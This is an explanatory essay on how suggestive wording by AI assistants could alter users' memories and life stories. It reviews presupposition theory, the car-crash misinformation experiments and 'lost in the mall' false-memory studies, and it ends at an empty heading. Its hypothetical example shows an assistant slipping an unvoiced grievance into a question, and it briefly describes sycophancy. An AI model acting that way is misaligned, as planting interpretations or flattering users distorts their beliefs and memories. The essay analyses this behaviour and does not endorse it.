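# Suggestive phrasing by language models and users' accounts of their own lives

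## How wording can suggest, and what a self-narrative is

Suggestive phrasing is wording that supplies content the other person has not given, or that signals which answer the speaker expects. In the early 1990s, its use in psychotherapy became a public worry. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) describes the fear at the time that therapists might wrongly convince some patients that they had been sexually abused as children, and that the patients would then recover "memories" of the abuse.

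AI assistants raise a similar question in more ordinary settings. They run on language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People tell the assistants about quarrels, illnesses and childhoods, and the assistants answer with questions, summaries and interpretations. The wording of those answers might change what people remember of an event or how they understand it.

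Suppose a user writes, "My manager moved my presentation to next week without asking me." One assistant replies, "How long has she been undermining you?" Another replies, "What happened when you found out?" Both replies ask the user to go on, but the first assumes three things the user never said: that the manager is a woman, that she is undermining the user, and that she has been doing so for some time.

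### Presupposition and the negation test

A presupposition is something a sentence assumes without stating. Linguists call the words and constructions that regularly carry presuppositions "triggers". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many, including verbs such as "stop" and "continue", the word "the", and clauses that begin with "before" or "after". For instance, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them.

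The usual way to find a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see which implications remain. "She stopped undermining you" implies that she once undermined you and that she no longer does. The negation, "She didn't stop undermining you", still implies that she once did, so this is the presupposition. The implication that she has stopped disappears because it is an ordinary entailment, a consequence of what the original sentence asserts. Presuppositions also tend to survive in questions ("Did she stop undermining you?") and after "maybe" or "if".

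The test has limits. A speaker can cancel the implication, as in "She didn't stop undermining you, because she never started." Some implications survive negation but disappear in an "if" clause. "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, while "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore recommends trying several kinds of sentence before deciding.

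Moldovan (2022), in *Questions, Presuppositions and Fallacies*, separates direct answers to a question from corrective ones. If a model asks "How long has she been undermining you?", the direct answers "Since March" and "Only this week" both accept that the undermining is real. To avoid accepting it, the user has to reject the question as asked with a corrective answer such as "I don't think she has."

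Many people will not bother to object to a question's presupposition. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained why by comparing conversation with baseball. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, he has played incorrectly, and the count is still three balls. But if a speaker says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", unless a listener objects. Lewis called this accommodation. Suppose a model asks how long the undermining has gone on, and the user types "about six months, I think". Both then proceed as if the undermining were settled, although nobody has claimed it happened.

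Accommodation works best when the new information is unremarkable and connects with something already said. A question about how long the manager had been embezzling would probably draw an immediate objection, whereas "undermining" is easier to accept because it fits a complaint the user did make. Moldovan notes that listeners also let a presupposition pass when they trust the speaker to know more than they do, or when the point seems too small to interrupt for. In the second case, they may accept it for the sake of the conversation without believing it.

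According to Moldovan, a question with a true presupposition can be unfair to someone who has not accepted it, while two people who both wrongly think that France has a king can fairly ask each other the king's age. So even if the manager really is undermining the user, the first reply would still supply a conclusion that the user had not voiced. Moldovan describes two fallacies that exploit controversial presuppositions. In one, a questioner tries to extract a commitment that the other person would refuse on reflection. In the other, a speaker uses a rhetorical question or a plain statement to persuade an audience of what it presupposes. A user can accommodate a presupposition in an assistant's reply even when the reply serves neither purpose.

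### Assertions, leading questions and framing

An assertion, such as "Your manager is undermining you," states its content as a claim, so the user can easily answer "No, she isn't." When a question presupposes the same content, the user has to set the question aside to dispute it.

A leading question supplies content the person answering has not given, or signals which answer the questioner expects. The "how long" question leads through its presupposition, but a question can lead without one. "She did it to get at you, didn't she?" openly presses for a yes. "Was she trying to undermine you?" leaves room for a no, but it is still leading because the questioner introduced the idea of undermining. This definition is broad, and the questions it covers vary a good deal in how much pressure they put on the person answering.

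Framing is the choice of words, categories and emphasis used to describe an event. "So she rescheduled you", "so she bumped you" and "so she overrode you" could all describe the same change to a calendar. The first makes the change sound like administration, and the last makes it sound like a use of authority. A user may find framing harder to correct than a false statement because each description arguably fits the facts.

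One reply can do several of these things together. In the manager example the user reported an act, the change of date, and an omission, the failure to ask. "How long has she been undermining you?" adds the following:

- The manager is a woman. The user had not said so.
- What she did was undermining. A scheduling decision becomes an injury to the user's standing, and possibly a deliberate one.
- It has gone on for some time and has not stopped. "How long has she been" turns one act into a pattern.

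"What happened when you found out?" adds much less. It presupposes that the user found out, which the message already implies, and that something happened then. It also directs the user to the moment of discovery and away from, say, the manager's reasons. An open invitation such as "Tell me what happened" adds no content and lets the user choose the topic.

Suggestion is also different from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model agrees with an opinion the user holds, but this user had expressed none about the manager's motives. The two can combine when a model introduces a grievance, the user adopts it, and the model then agrees with the user about it in later replies.

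### Why a suggestion can outlast the conversation

Autobiographical memory is memory for the events and facts of one's own life. People reconstruct these events when they recall them. On the account that *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* summarises, they store the features of an event separately and recombine them at recall. Frederic Bartlett's 1932 experiments gave early evidence that reconstruction can change what people recall. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* describes how his participants retold "War of the Ghosts", a Native American story from outside their own culture. They changed the order of events and dropped elements that did not fit their expectations. They also added causal connections that they felt were missing, and "She moved it because she wants to undermine me" is a connection of this kind.

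*Why might animals remember?* points out that reconstructed memories are not necessarily unreliable, and that errors researchers can reliably produce in a laboratory may be much less common outside it. We therefore should not conclude that memory is mostly wrong.

Because memory is reconstructed, people have to work out where a remembered detail came from, a process called source monitoring. Johnson and Mitchell explain in *Source Monitoring* that memories carry no label of origin, so people infer it from the features that come to mind. Memories of things they saw tend to contain more detail about sensations, place and time, while memories of things they imagined tend to contain more traces of the effort of imagining. But the two overlap, and some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. People make most of these judgements quickly, but they check more carefully when a mistake would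 have serious consequences, for example by recalling that a friend they "remember" at a party was out of town that week.

People can easily mistake their own inferences for things they were told. In one experiment that Johnson and Mitchell describe, people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and they often remembered hearing that he had broken it. They had inferred that it broke while understanding the sentence. People also confuse two sources more often when the sources are more similar in meaning, and a conversation about an event is bound to be similar in meaning to the event.

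The misinformation effect occurs when the confusion involves false information that people encountered after witnessing an event, and their reports of the event become less accurate. The best-known studies varied the wording of questions about a filmed car crash. A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. The manager example could also involve a subtler error. A month later, the user might remember every detail of the rescheduling correctly but misremember where the idea that the manager was undermining them came from, believing they had realised it unprompted.

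### Self-narrative and narrative identity

A self-narrative is the story a person tells, to themselves or others, about what has happened to them and who they are. It can cover as little as one bad week at work or as much as a whole life. The psychologist Dan McAdams developed the most influential theory of whole-life stories. He argues that identity itself takes the form of such a story, with settings, characters, a plot and themes, and that people begin to build it in late adolescence and young adulthood. The story is based on autobiographical facts but goes well beyond them, because people choose which experiences to include and how to interpret them.

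*Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) defines narrative identity as a person's internalised and evolving life story, which joins a reconstructed past to an imagined future and gives the life some unity and purpose. Researchers study it by asking people to describe scenes from their lives and scoring the accounts for particular features. One is agency, the degree to which the narrator can affect their own life. Another is redemption, in which a bad event leads to something good, and its opposite is contamination, in which a good event turns bad. The user with the postponed presentation could tell a contamination story ("I finally had my chance and she spoiled it") or a redemption story ("I was angry, but the extra week made it a better talk").

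Meaning making is drawing a conclusion about oneself from an event. Scores range from no meaning, through a concrete lesson ("confirm dates in writing"), to an insight about life in general. An assistant's interpretation could have its broadest effect here, because a conclusion about what sort of person one is applies to much more than a single meeting.

People develop their self-narratives with help from others. In experiments that McAdams and McLean review, people told more personally elaborated stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones. A separate study followed romantic couples over a short period. When partners interpreted a shared memory more similarly, the one who had told it was more likely to hold the same interpretation later. This study was not an experiment, so partners may simply agree more often about interpretations that were already firm. Whether an assistant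 can have the same effect as a partner is a further question, and philosophers have begun to ask how composing a self-narrative with the help of technology affects it.

People who tell redemptive stories tend to report better mental health, but good health may itself make redemptive stories easier to tell. Some evidence on the direction comes from a study in which psychotherapy patients wrote short accounts before each of at least 12 sessions. Agency increased in the accounts before the patients' symptoms improved. McAdams and McLean regard such results as consistent with an effect of the story on health, but say considerably more research is needed.

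A person's life story may also limit what they take in and what they can later recall, according to the accounts of autobiographical memory that *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* draws on. If so, a user who has settled on "my manager undermines me" should recall the manager's slights more easily than her favours.

### Four outcomes that wording might change

Discussions of suggestion often fail to distinguish between what a person reports, what they believe happened, what they remember, and what they think it means. The table shows these four things for the user who received the "undermining" reply.

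| Outcome | A question that would measure it | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Please describe what happened." | The user writes that the manager "keeps undermining" them. |
| Belief | "How likely is it that she has done this before?" | The user now thinks earlier interference likely. |
| Recollection | "What do you see or hear when you think back?" | The user pictures her dismissing them at an earlier meeting. |
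| Meaning | "What does this say about you or your work?" | The user concludes, "I let people walk over me." |

A person's report of remembering something is a poor guide to whether they recollect it. Brewin and Andrews cite a study of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn in which two-thirds of participants appeared to say they had memories of film footage that did not exist. When questioned more closely, 80% of them turned out to mean only that they believed the footage existed. Brewin and Andrews would reserve the term "full memory" for a recollective experience, such as a visual image, that the person is confident is accurate.

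Belief and recollection can each exist without the other. Most people are sure that they had a first birthday but recollect nothing of it. *Unringing the bell* recounts the reverse case of the psychologist Jean Piaget, who kept a vivid image of his nanny fighting off a kidnapper long after he learned that she had invented the attack. Research reviewed in *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* indicates that when other people contradict a memory, belief in the event weakens more easily than recollection of it. Meaning can also change while report, belief and recollection stay the same. For example, the user may come to see the same rescheduling as proof of a failing career.

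Suppose the user tells a friend the next day that the manager has been undermining them for months. The assistant's question may have led the user to believe this, or the user may have thought so all along and left it out of the first message. Retelling the story to anyone might have strengthened that belief. Assistants may also give such replies mainly to people who already sound aggrieved.

A randomised comparison would address these alternatives. Researchers would have many people describe the same kind of event, randomly assign each person a reply, and keep the rest of the conversation the same. Later they would measure the four outcomes separately, in neutral words. If the groups differed by more than chance would produce, the wording of the reply caused the difference. A third group who read "Your manager is undermining you" would help show whether the presupposition matters or only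 the idea it carries. If the asserted and presupposed versions had equal effects, the grammar of the question would have added little.

To distinguish belief from politeness, researchers should have someone other than the assistant ask the later questions and invite people to correct anything the assistant got wrong. To find out whether memories have become less accurate, researchers need a record of the event, which is why so many memory experiments use films or staged incidents. No such record exists for the meaning of an event, so a comparison can show that the first reply led more people to see their manager as an enemy, but not whether they were wrong about her.

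## Experiments on question wording and eyewitness memory

In most experiments on suggestive questions, students watch a film or slides of a car accident and then answer differently worded questions about it. Many of the best-known results date from the 1970s, and some have held up better than others.

### Verbs and the speed of a crash

*Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (Loftus and Palmer, 1974) reports the most famous of these experiments. Forty-five students watched seven clips of traffic accidents. After each clip they wrote an account of the accident and then answered questions about it. One question asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students got this wording, and four other groups of nine got "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" in place of "hit". The mean estimate was 40.8 miles per hour among students who read "smashed" and 31.8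 among those who read "contacted".

The students were poor judges of speed. Four of the clips showed staged crashes at known speeds. On average, the students estimated the speed of a 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph, and of two 40 mph crashes at 39.7 and 36.1 mph.

A higher estimate does not prove that a memory has changed, because a student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 mph might take "smashed" as a hint. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, in which 150 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Fifty students then read the speed question with "smashed", fifty read it with "hit", and fifty got no question about speed. A week later, all of them answered "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

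Nobody had mentioned glass to these students. If the verb caused the difference, it made the accident seem more violent, and the students then inferred a detail common in violent accidents. The verb also seemed to affect reports of glass beyond its effect on speed estimates. Among students who had put the speed at 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, against 9% of the "hit" group. Overall, about two-thirds of the "smashed" group correctly said they had seen no glass.

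Zwaan reports in *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* that Elizabeth Loftus told him the students may have heard glass breaking, although they saw no broken glass. All three groups would have heard the same sound, so it cannot explain why their answers differed. But some students who answered "yes" may have combined a real sound with the suggestion in the question.

### Attempts to repeat the verb effect

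Other researchers have often failed to reproduce the effect of the verb on speed estimates. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) list failures from 1978, 1988 and 2021, and other studies in which the effect appeared only under some conditions, such as an accident in an unfamiliar setting. They noticed that Loftus and Palmer's students had written an account of the accident before estimating the speed, a step that all the published replications had left out.

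Holmes and colleagues restored the written account for some participants and gave others an unrelated task. In total, 1,204 adults watched a short clip of a two-car accident online. The "smashed" and "hit" groups did not differ reliably in their speed estimates, whether or not participants had written an account first. In a further experiment, everyone wrote an account, and the researchers replaced "hit" with "contacted" to make the contrast stronger. They again found no overall difference. Each comparison had roughly 200 people per verb.

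The participants did understand the verbs differently. The researchers also asked what speed each verb would imply if a friend used it to describe some other accident. The table shows the answers from the last experiment beside the 1974 estimates.

| Verb | Mean estimate for the filmed crashes (Loftus and Palmer) | Speed the verb implies (Holmes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Smashed | 40.8 mph | 59.1 mph |
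| Collided | 39.3 mph | 47.5 mph |
| Bumped | 38.1 mph | 15.4 mph |
| Hit | 34.0 mph | 39.4 mph |
| Contacted | 31.8 mph | 17.6 mph |

"Bumped" implies the lowest speed of the five verbs, yet in 1974 it produced higher speed estimates than "hit". Only nine students saw each verb, so the original order may be partly due to chance.

Holmes and colleagues found that people who wrote shorter descriptions of the accident were more likely to show the expected effect of the verb. They suggest that a richer memory of an event protects people from later framing. The analysis was exploratory, though the pattern appeared again in the last experiment. It is also a correlation, and telling people to write an account made no difference on average, so the longer descriptions may have come from people who had watched more closely.

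These null results have limits too. The researchers used a single clip, and they point out that people now see far more crashes on screen than students did in the 1970s. They also did not ask about broken glass a week later, so they did not test that finding. Zwaan and his collaborators are preparing a replication in about 20 languages. One difficulty is finding translations of "hit" and "smashed" that convey the same force as the English verbs.

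### Objects that a question presupposes

The word "smashed" arguably fits any collision, so choosing it is a matter of framing. A question can also presuppose something that was not there. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) summarises an experiment in which Loftus and Zanni (1975) showed 100 students a film of a multiple-car accident. Half the students then read questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", which presupposes that there was one. The other half read the questions with "a" instead of "the", which removes the presupposition. Students who read "the" were more likely to report having seen an object, whether or not the film had shown it.

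The students in that experiment answered the suggestive question straight after the film. The word "the" may have changed what they remembered, or it may only have suggested an answer. Loftus addressed this by asking a neutral question later. In one experiment, 150 students watched a film of an accident, and half of them then read a question about how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. A week later, 17.3% of these students said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7% of those whose question didn't mention it.

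A question can also presuppose a number. Loftus showed 40 students a film in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class. Half then read the question "Was the leader of the four demonstrators who entered the classroom a male?" and the other half read the same question with "twelve" instead of "four". A week later, the students who had read "four" recalled 6.40 demonstrators on average, and those who had read "twelve" recalled 8.85. Only two students in each group repeated the number from their question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded them. The others seem to have shifted towards the suggested number without adopting it.

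Merely mentioning a barn might make it sound familiar a week later. Loftus tested this by showing another 150 students a film shot from inside a car and giving each student one of three questionnaires about it. One asked directly about five things that were not in the film, as in "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another presupposed them, as in "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" The third did not mention them. A week later, all the students answered the direct questions. On average, they said yes to 29.2% of the absent items if their first questionnaire had presupposed them, 15.6% if it had asked about them directly, and 8.4% if it had not mentioned them. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance, so most of the effect came from the presupposition.

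Loftus also reports an unpublished study in which the questions concerned people's own lives. Forty people thought they were taking part in market research on headache products. Those who were asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week. Those who were asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently" reported an average of 0.7. Headaches are closer than a car crash to the things people tell an assistant about, but the study shows less about memory because Loftus had no record of anyone's headaches and did not ask again later. People may also have taken the adverb as a guide to how bad a headache had to be to count.

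### Presuppositions, assertions and scrutiny

People may accept a presupposition that they would have challenged as an assertion, partly because the question directs their attention elsewhere. Students who read about the barn, for example, had to think about the car's speed. Loftus suggests that people use the presupposed object to decide where in memory to look for the answer. If they find no barn there, they may add one to their picture of the scene so that they can answer.

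The questionnaires also let students answer the question about the twelve demonstrators only by circling "yes" or "no", whereas someone writing to an assistant can type a correction.

The school bus experiment compared questions that presupposed a bus with questions that asked whether there was one. No group read the assertion "There was a school bus in the film," so the experiment does not show that presuppositions are harder to resist than assertions.

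*Leading Questions and Memory: Pragmatic Constraints* (Dodd and Bradshaw, 1980) tested whether people scrutinise presuppositions. Earlier research on persuasion had found that people discount assertions from a source with something to gain. They might not discount presuppositions, because a listener has to accept a presupposition for the sentence to make sense. Dodd and Bradshaw showed 106 university students slides of an accident. Some students then read questions that presupposed four things not in the slides, including a red car and some bushes. Some of these students also read that the lawyer for the driver who caused the accident had prepared the questions. Two days later, all the students answered neutral questions about the same objects.

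Students who knew nothing about the source of the questions reported an average of 0.94 of the four absent objects. Those who thought the questions came from the lawyer reported an average of 0.54, which was not reliably different from the average of 0.43 among students whose questions had presupposed none of the objects.

In a second experiment, 111 high-school students read a witness's account of the accident instead of a questionnaire. When the account presupposed three things that had not been there and came from a bystander, the students later reported an average of 1.11 of them. They reported 0.78 when the same account came from the driver at fault, and 0.58 when the account left out the presuppositions. So people can question a presupposition when they have a reason to. Dodd and Bradshaw did not include assertions either, so it is plausible but untested in both studies that people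 question presuppositions less readily than assertions.

These experiments did not test a source in an assistant's position. The lawyer and the driver both had a motive to mislead, though the driver had seen the accident and the lawyer presumably had not. An assistant that asks how long a manager has been undermining someone has not seen any of the events, but it has no obvious stake in the conflict, so a user may see little reason to be cautious.

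### Stop signs and yield signs

In the experiments with absent objects, the suggestion added something to the scene. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) tested what happens when a suggestion contradicts something people saw. They showed 195 students 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun turned a corner and knocked down a pedestrian. Half the students saw the car waiting at a stop sign, and the other half at a yield sign. Straight afterwards, the students answered 20 questions. One was whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign" or, in the other version, at the yield sign.

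Twenty minutes later, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair. Among students whose question had named the correct sign, 75% chose the correct slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign. Guessing would have produced 50%. The students were looking at the original picture when they chose, so a verbal prompt cannot fully explain why so many did not choose it.

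The researchers repeated the experiment with other objects. Eighty people saw slides of a car hitting a man in a parking lot, with details such as a pair of skis leaning against a tree. They then read a description, which in some cases mentioned a shovel instead of the skis. They chose the correct slide 55.3% of the time after reading a wrong detail and 70.8% when the description left the detail out.

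### What happens to the original memory

Suppose someone sees a stop sign, reads about a yield sign, and later picks the yield sign. Several explanations are possible:

- **Overwriting.** The person stored the stop sign, and the yield sign then replaced it.
- **Blocking.** Both signs are in memory, but the newer one keeps the older one from coming to mind.
- **Source confusion.** The person can recall both signs, or only the yield sign, and wrongly takes the yield sign for something in the slides.
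- **Gap filling.** The person never noticed the stop sign, or had already forgotten it, and answers with the only sign they know about.
- **Compliance.** The person remembers the stop sign but trusts the questionnaire more, or wants to give the researchers the result they seem to be after.

Loftus and Palmer proposed in 1974 that people combine what they saw with what they later hear until they can no longer tell which source a detail came from.

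To test for compliance, Loftus and colleagues told 90 participants after the picture test that their questionnaire might have mentioned the wrong sign, then asked which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 people who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two (12%) now gave both answers correctly. The rest were apparently not hiding an accurate memory. But the test was not very sensitive, since only 43% of the people who had chosen the correct slide got both answers right. It also cannot distinguish overwriting from gap filling, because a person who never noticed the stop sign would fail it too.

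The researchers next asked how many people had noticed the sign. Another 90 participants saw the slides and then filled in a sketch of the junction. When the sketch included the car at the corner, 60% of those who had seen a stop sign and 52% of those who had seen a yield sign drew or named it correctly. At least half of the participants had therefore stored the sign in memory. Others may have stored it without drawing it, but many people could still have had no memory of the sign and taken that detail from the questionnaire.

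### McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test

McCloskey and Zaragoza argued in 1985 that gap filling and compliance could explain the results without any change to the original memory. Their argument was controversial partly because Loftus had claimed that memories could be altered. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) recall that this idea had bothered many people, since textbooks taught that memories are permanent once stored and that forgetting is a failure to retrieve them.

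In McCloskey and Zaragoza's version, people saw a slide of a man with a hammer and then read a text that mentioned either a screwdriver or just a "tool". The usual test would have them choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. The modified test replaced the screwdriver with a wrench, which had appeared in neither the slides nor the text. If reading about the screwdriver had damaged the memory of the hammer, people who read about it should still choose the hammer less often than people who read about a "tool". If it had only supplied an answer to people who did not know what they had seen, the two groups should choose the hammer equally often.

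Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people see the hammer and 40 still remember it at the test. If they have read only about a "tool", the other 60 guess and 30 of them guess right, for a total of 70 correct. Now suppose they have read about the screwdriver instead, and 30 of the 60 who do not remember the hammer choose the screwdriver because they remember reading about it. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 guess right. The total falls to 55, although reading about the screwdriver has not erased anyone's memory of the hammer. These totals are close to the 70.8% and 55.3% in the experiment with the skis and the shovel. The bottom row of the table adds overwriting, in which reading about the screwdriver erases 10 people's memory of the hammer.

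| What the suggestion does | Correct out of 100, hammer or screwdriver | Correct out of 100, hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (people read only "tool") | 70 | 70 |
| Fills gaps | 55 | 70 |
| Fills gaps and overwrites 10 memories | 45 | 65 |

McCloskey and Zaragoza found no effect of the suggestion on the modified test, and concluded that it had not changed the original memory. Their result is evidence against widespread overwriting, but it is compatible with source confusion, because someone who remembers both tools and thinks the screwdriver was in the slides will still choose the hammer when the alternative is a wrench.

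Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test could easily miss slight damage to memory. As the table shows, people who lose their memory of the hammer still have an even chance of guessing it, so 10 lost memories reduce the number of correct answers by only 5. They cited an honours thesis by Benzing (1985), who had people spread points over several alternatives according to their confidence in each. With this scoring, people who had read the misinformation did worse on the modified test too. But the effect was much smaller than on the usual test, and Loftus and her co-authors conceded that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who had never stored the original detail.

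Loftus and colleagues also objected that the test does not allow for a memory that mixes the two sources. In an earlier experiment by Loftus, people saw a green car, and some of them later read that it was blue. When they picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips, those who had read "blue" tended to choose blue or a bluish green. Such a blend suggests that the new information had altered the memory, though a person who remembered both colours might also deliberately choose one in between. Against this explanation, Loftus and colleagues cited how strongly people insisted on their blended answers. They admitted that researchers may never be able to rule out an inaccessible trace of the original memory, and thought it more useful to study when people sincerely report the wrong thing.

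The dispute matters most for whether a later correction can recover the original memory. If the hammer is still in memory, a better question or a warning might bring it back, whereas an overwritten memory is gone. When an assistant tells someone that a manager is "undermining" them, there may be nothing to recover, because the person may never have thought about the manager's motives. On McCloskey and Zaragoza's account, a suggestion can fill that gap.

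### Delay, attention and confidence

The effect depends on how well people remember the event when they read the suggestion. Loftus and colleagues showed the Datsun slides to 648 students and tested them at intervals of up to a week. Of the students who read nothing about a sign, up to 87% chose correctly at first, but by the second day they were guessing. Others read about the wrong sign, either right after the slides or just before the test. Averaged over delays from 20 minutes to a week, 46% of those who read it early chose correctly, compared with 31.5% of those who read it late.

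The researchers concluded that a weak memory is easier to alter. However, late misinformation was also more recent when participants were tested, and the design could not separate the two explanations. The researchers acknowledged this in a footnote, explaining that a fuller design would have needed nearly three times as many students. A 1977 study by Dooling and Christiaansen found the opposite pattern, with early misinformation doing more harm. In that study, the misinformation was the name of a famous person the participants already knew a lot about. Delay is still a concern for assistants, because people often tell them about events from days or years before.

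Attention also matters. The traffic sign was a peripheral detail of an accident in which a car hits a pedestrian. In the drawing experiment, when the sketch left out the car, people concentrated on the crosswalk where the collision happened, and only about a third included the correct sign. If people store peripheral details less reliably, it should be easier to mislead them about those details. The researchers did not test this directly, since they never misled anyone about the collision itself.

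A suggestion may also work better when it is close to what people remember. In the experiments by Holmes and colleagues, people who thought "smashed" was far more severe than "contacted" were less likely to show the verb effect than those who saw a smaller difference. Perhaps they ignored an extreme word because it seemed a poor description of the crash they had watched.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether suggestion has affected a memory. The students who saw the Datsun rated how sure they were of each choice, and they were normally surer when they were right. But reading about either the correct sign or the wrong one made them more confident. Among those who read about the wrong sign just before the test, students who chose wrongly were more confident than those who chose correctly.

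## Experiments that suggest false events from a person's own past

Few adults remember much about being five, and they often rely on relatives for the rest. They might therefore accept a false suggestion about their childhood, even though they know their own lives much better than the students in the car-crash experiments knew the strangers they watched on a screen. Psychologists have tested this by trying to persuade adults that they had a childhood experience which the researchers made up.

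### The "lost in the mall" procedure

Loftus and Pickrell (1995), in *The Formation of False Memories*, reported the first of these experiments. They gave 24 adults short accounts of four childhood events, supposedly from an older relative. Three of the events were true, and the researchers had invented the fourth, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall. By the end, six people (25%) reported remembering at least part of the invented event. Loftus and Pickrell called this an "existence proof" that suggestion can produce such memories, and said they could not estimate how many people were susceptible.

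Critics objected to the small sample, and to the lack of any clear definition of a "full" or "partial" memory. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Mall Again*, therefore repeated the experiment with 123 adults in Ireland. They followed these steps:

1. A parent or other older relative described real events from the participant's childhood, leaving out traumatic ones and stories the family often retold. The relative also said where the family used to shop, who came along and which shops the child liked.
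2. The relative said whether the participant had ever got lost in a shopping centre. The researchers excluded 63 people, about a third of those who started, because their relatives thought it might have happened.
3. The researchers wrote a false story around the family's details. In one, the participant ran ahead to the sweets aisle of a named local shop, lost their mother and cried until an elderly lady helped.
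4. The participant read the three true stories and the false one, which always came third, and wrote down anything they remembered about each.
5. One to two weeks later, an interviewer discussed all four events with the participant by video, using prompts such as "Think about it a bit more, it might come back to you".
6. After another week or two, the interviewer did the same again. The participant then said whether they remembered each event and, if not, whether they believed it had happened. Only after this did the interviewer reveal that one story was false.

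Trained coders read the answers for signs of memory and found a false memory in 15% of participants after the written stage, 19% after the first interview and 35% after the second. Murphy and colleagues had decided in advance to count any rate from 15% to 35% as a successful replication. In the original study, the rate stayed much the same throughout. Murphy and colleagues suggest that theirs rose because the interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate when they could not recall something.

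Most of these memories were partial. The coders judged that 8% of participants had a full memory, meaning that they substantially remembered the event, and 27% had a partial one, which required only some element of memory. People with a false memory rated its clarity at 3.2 on average on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.1 for their true memories. When the interviewer asked which story was false, 85% of all participants chose correctly, though some may have done so by elimination, because many of the true events were familiar family stories.

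Only 14% of the participants themselves said they remembered getting lost, but another 52% said they believed it had happened. Eight of the 17 people who claimed to remember it had already described a memory at the written stage, before any interview. The false story they had just read may have prompted those memories too, but a few of them may really have got lost and their relatives may have forgotten.

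Every participant went through the whole procedure, so the experiment shows what the steps can do together but not how much each one contributes.

### Eight studies on one scale

Other researchers have used the same method with different events. Their published rates of false memory in healthy young adults range from 0% to 65%, partly because each team defined false memory differently. *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) combined the final interviews of 423 people and had new raters score them all in the same way. The invented events included a hot-air balloon ride, a prank on a teacher and an accident with a punch bowl at a wedding.

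A report counted as a false memory if it showed at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery, and details that went beyond the suggestion. It did not count if the person ended by saying they had no memory of the event, however vivid the description. By these rules, 30.4% of people had a false memory, including about 22% whose false memory was rated full or better. A further 23% accepted the event to some degree without seeming to remember it. Another 10% described it vividly but denied remembering it, and the remaining 36% showed no sign of accepting it.

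Some versions of the procedure produced more false memories than others:

| Feature of the procedure | False memories when present | False memories when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Details specific to the person, such as a real teacher's name | 39.6% | 24.0% |
| Instructions to imagine the event | 37.3% | 19.0% |
| A doctored photo of the event | 25.9% | 33.6% |
| Personal details and imagination, without a photo | 46.1% | 26.3% |

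Scoboria and colleagues suggest that the photo result arises because a picture fixes how the event looked and leaves people less to imagine. However, every photo showed a balloon ride, so the choice of event could also explain the difference. The 46.1% figure comes from only 89 people in three studies. Nobody randomly assigned participants to these combinations, and the studies also differed in other ways. Personal details and imagination are plausible causes, but the table does not establish how large their effects are.

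### Imagination inflation

Imagining an event can make people more confident that it happened, even when nobody tells them it did. Psychologists call this imagination inflation. Maryanne Garry, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues demonstrated it in 1996. They asked people how confident they were that various events had happened to them as children, such as breaking a window with a hand. Later the participants imagined some of the events they had rated unlikely, then rated the whole list again. Their confidence rose more for the events they had imagined than for the others.

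Imagining the broken window may simply have helped some people recall a real one. Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger avoided this problem in 1998 by using actions they could observe. Participants performed some small actions in the laboratory, such as breaking a toothpick, and imagined performing others. Afterwards, they were more likely to say they had performed an action if they had imagined it.

In 2001, Kathy Pezdek and Rebecca Eddy raised a statistical objection based on regression to the mean. If someone gives an unusually low rating partly by chance, their next rating will tend to be higher whether or not they imagine anything. Garry and her colleagues accepted that this had contributed to their results, but pointed out that it should raise the ratings of imagined and unimagined events equally.

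In later studies, people also became more confident that a childhood event had occurred after explaining how it could have happened or paraphrasing a description of it, so vivid imagery may not be necessary. One explanation is that all these tasks make the event feel familiar, which people take as a sign that it happened. Another is that people mistake imagined details for remembered ones, a failure of source monitoring.

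These experiments usually measure belief, and people can become more confident that an event happened without forming a detailed memory of it. Some people also seem more susceptible than others. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of more imagination inflation among people who score high on absorption, a tendency to become deeply involved in thoughts and experiences.

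### Recovered-memory therapy

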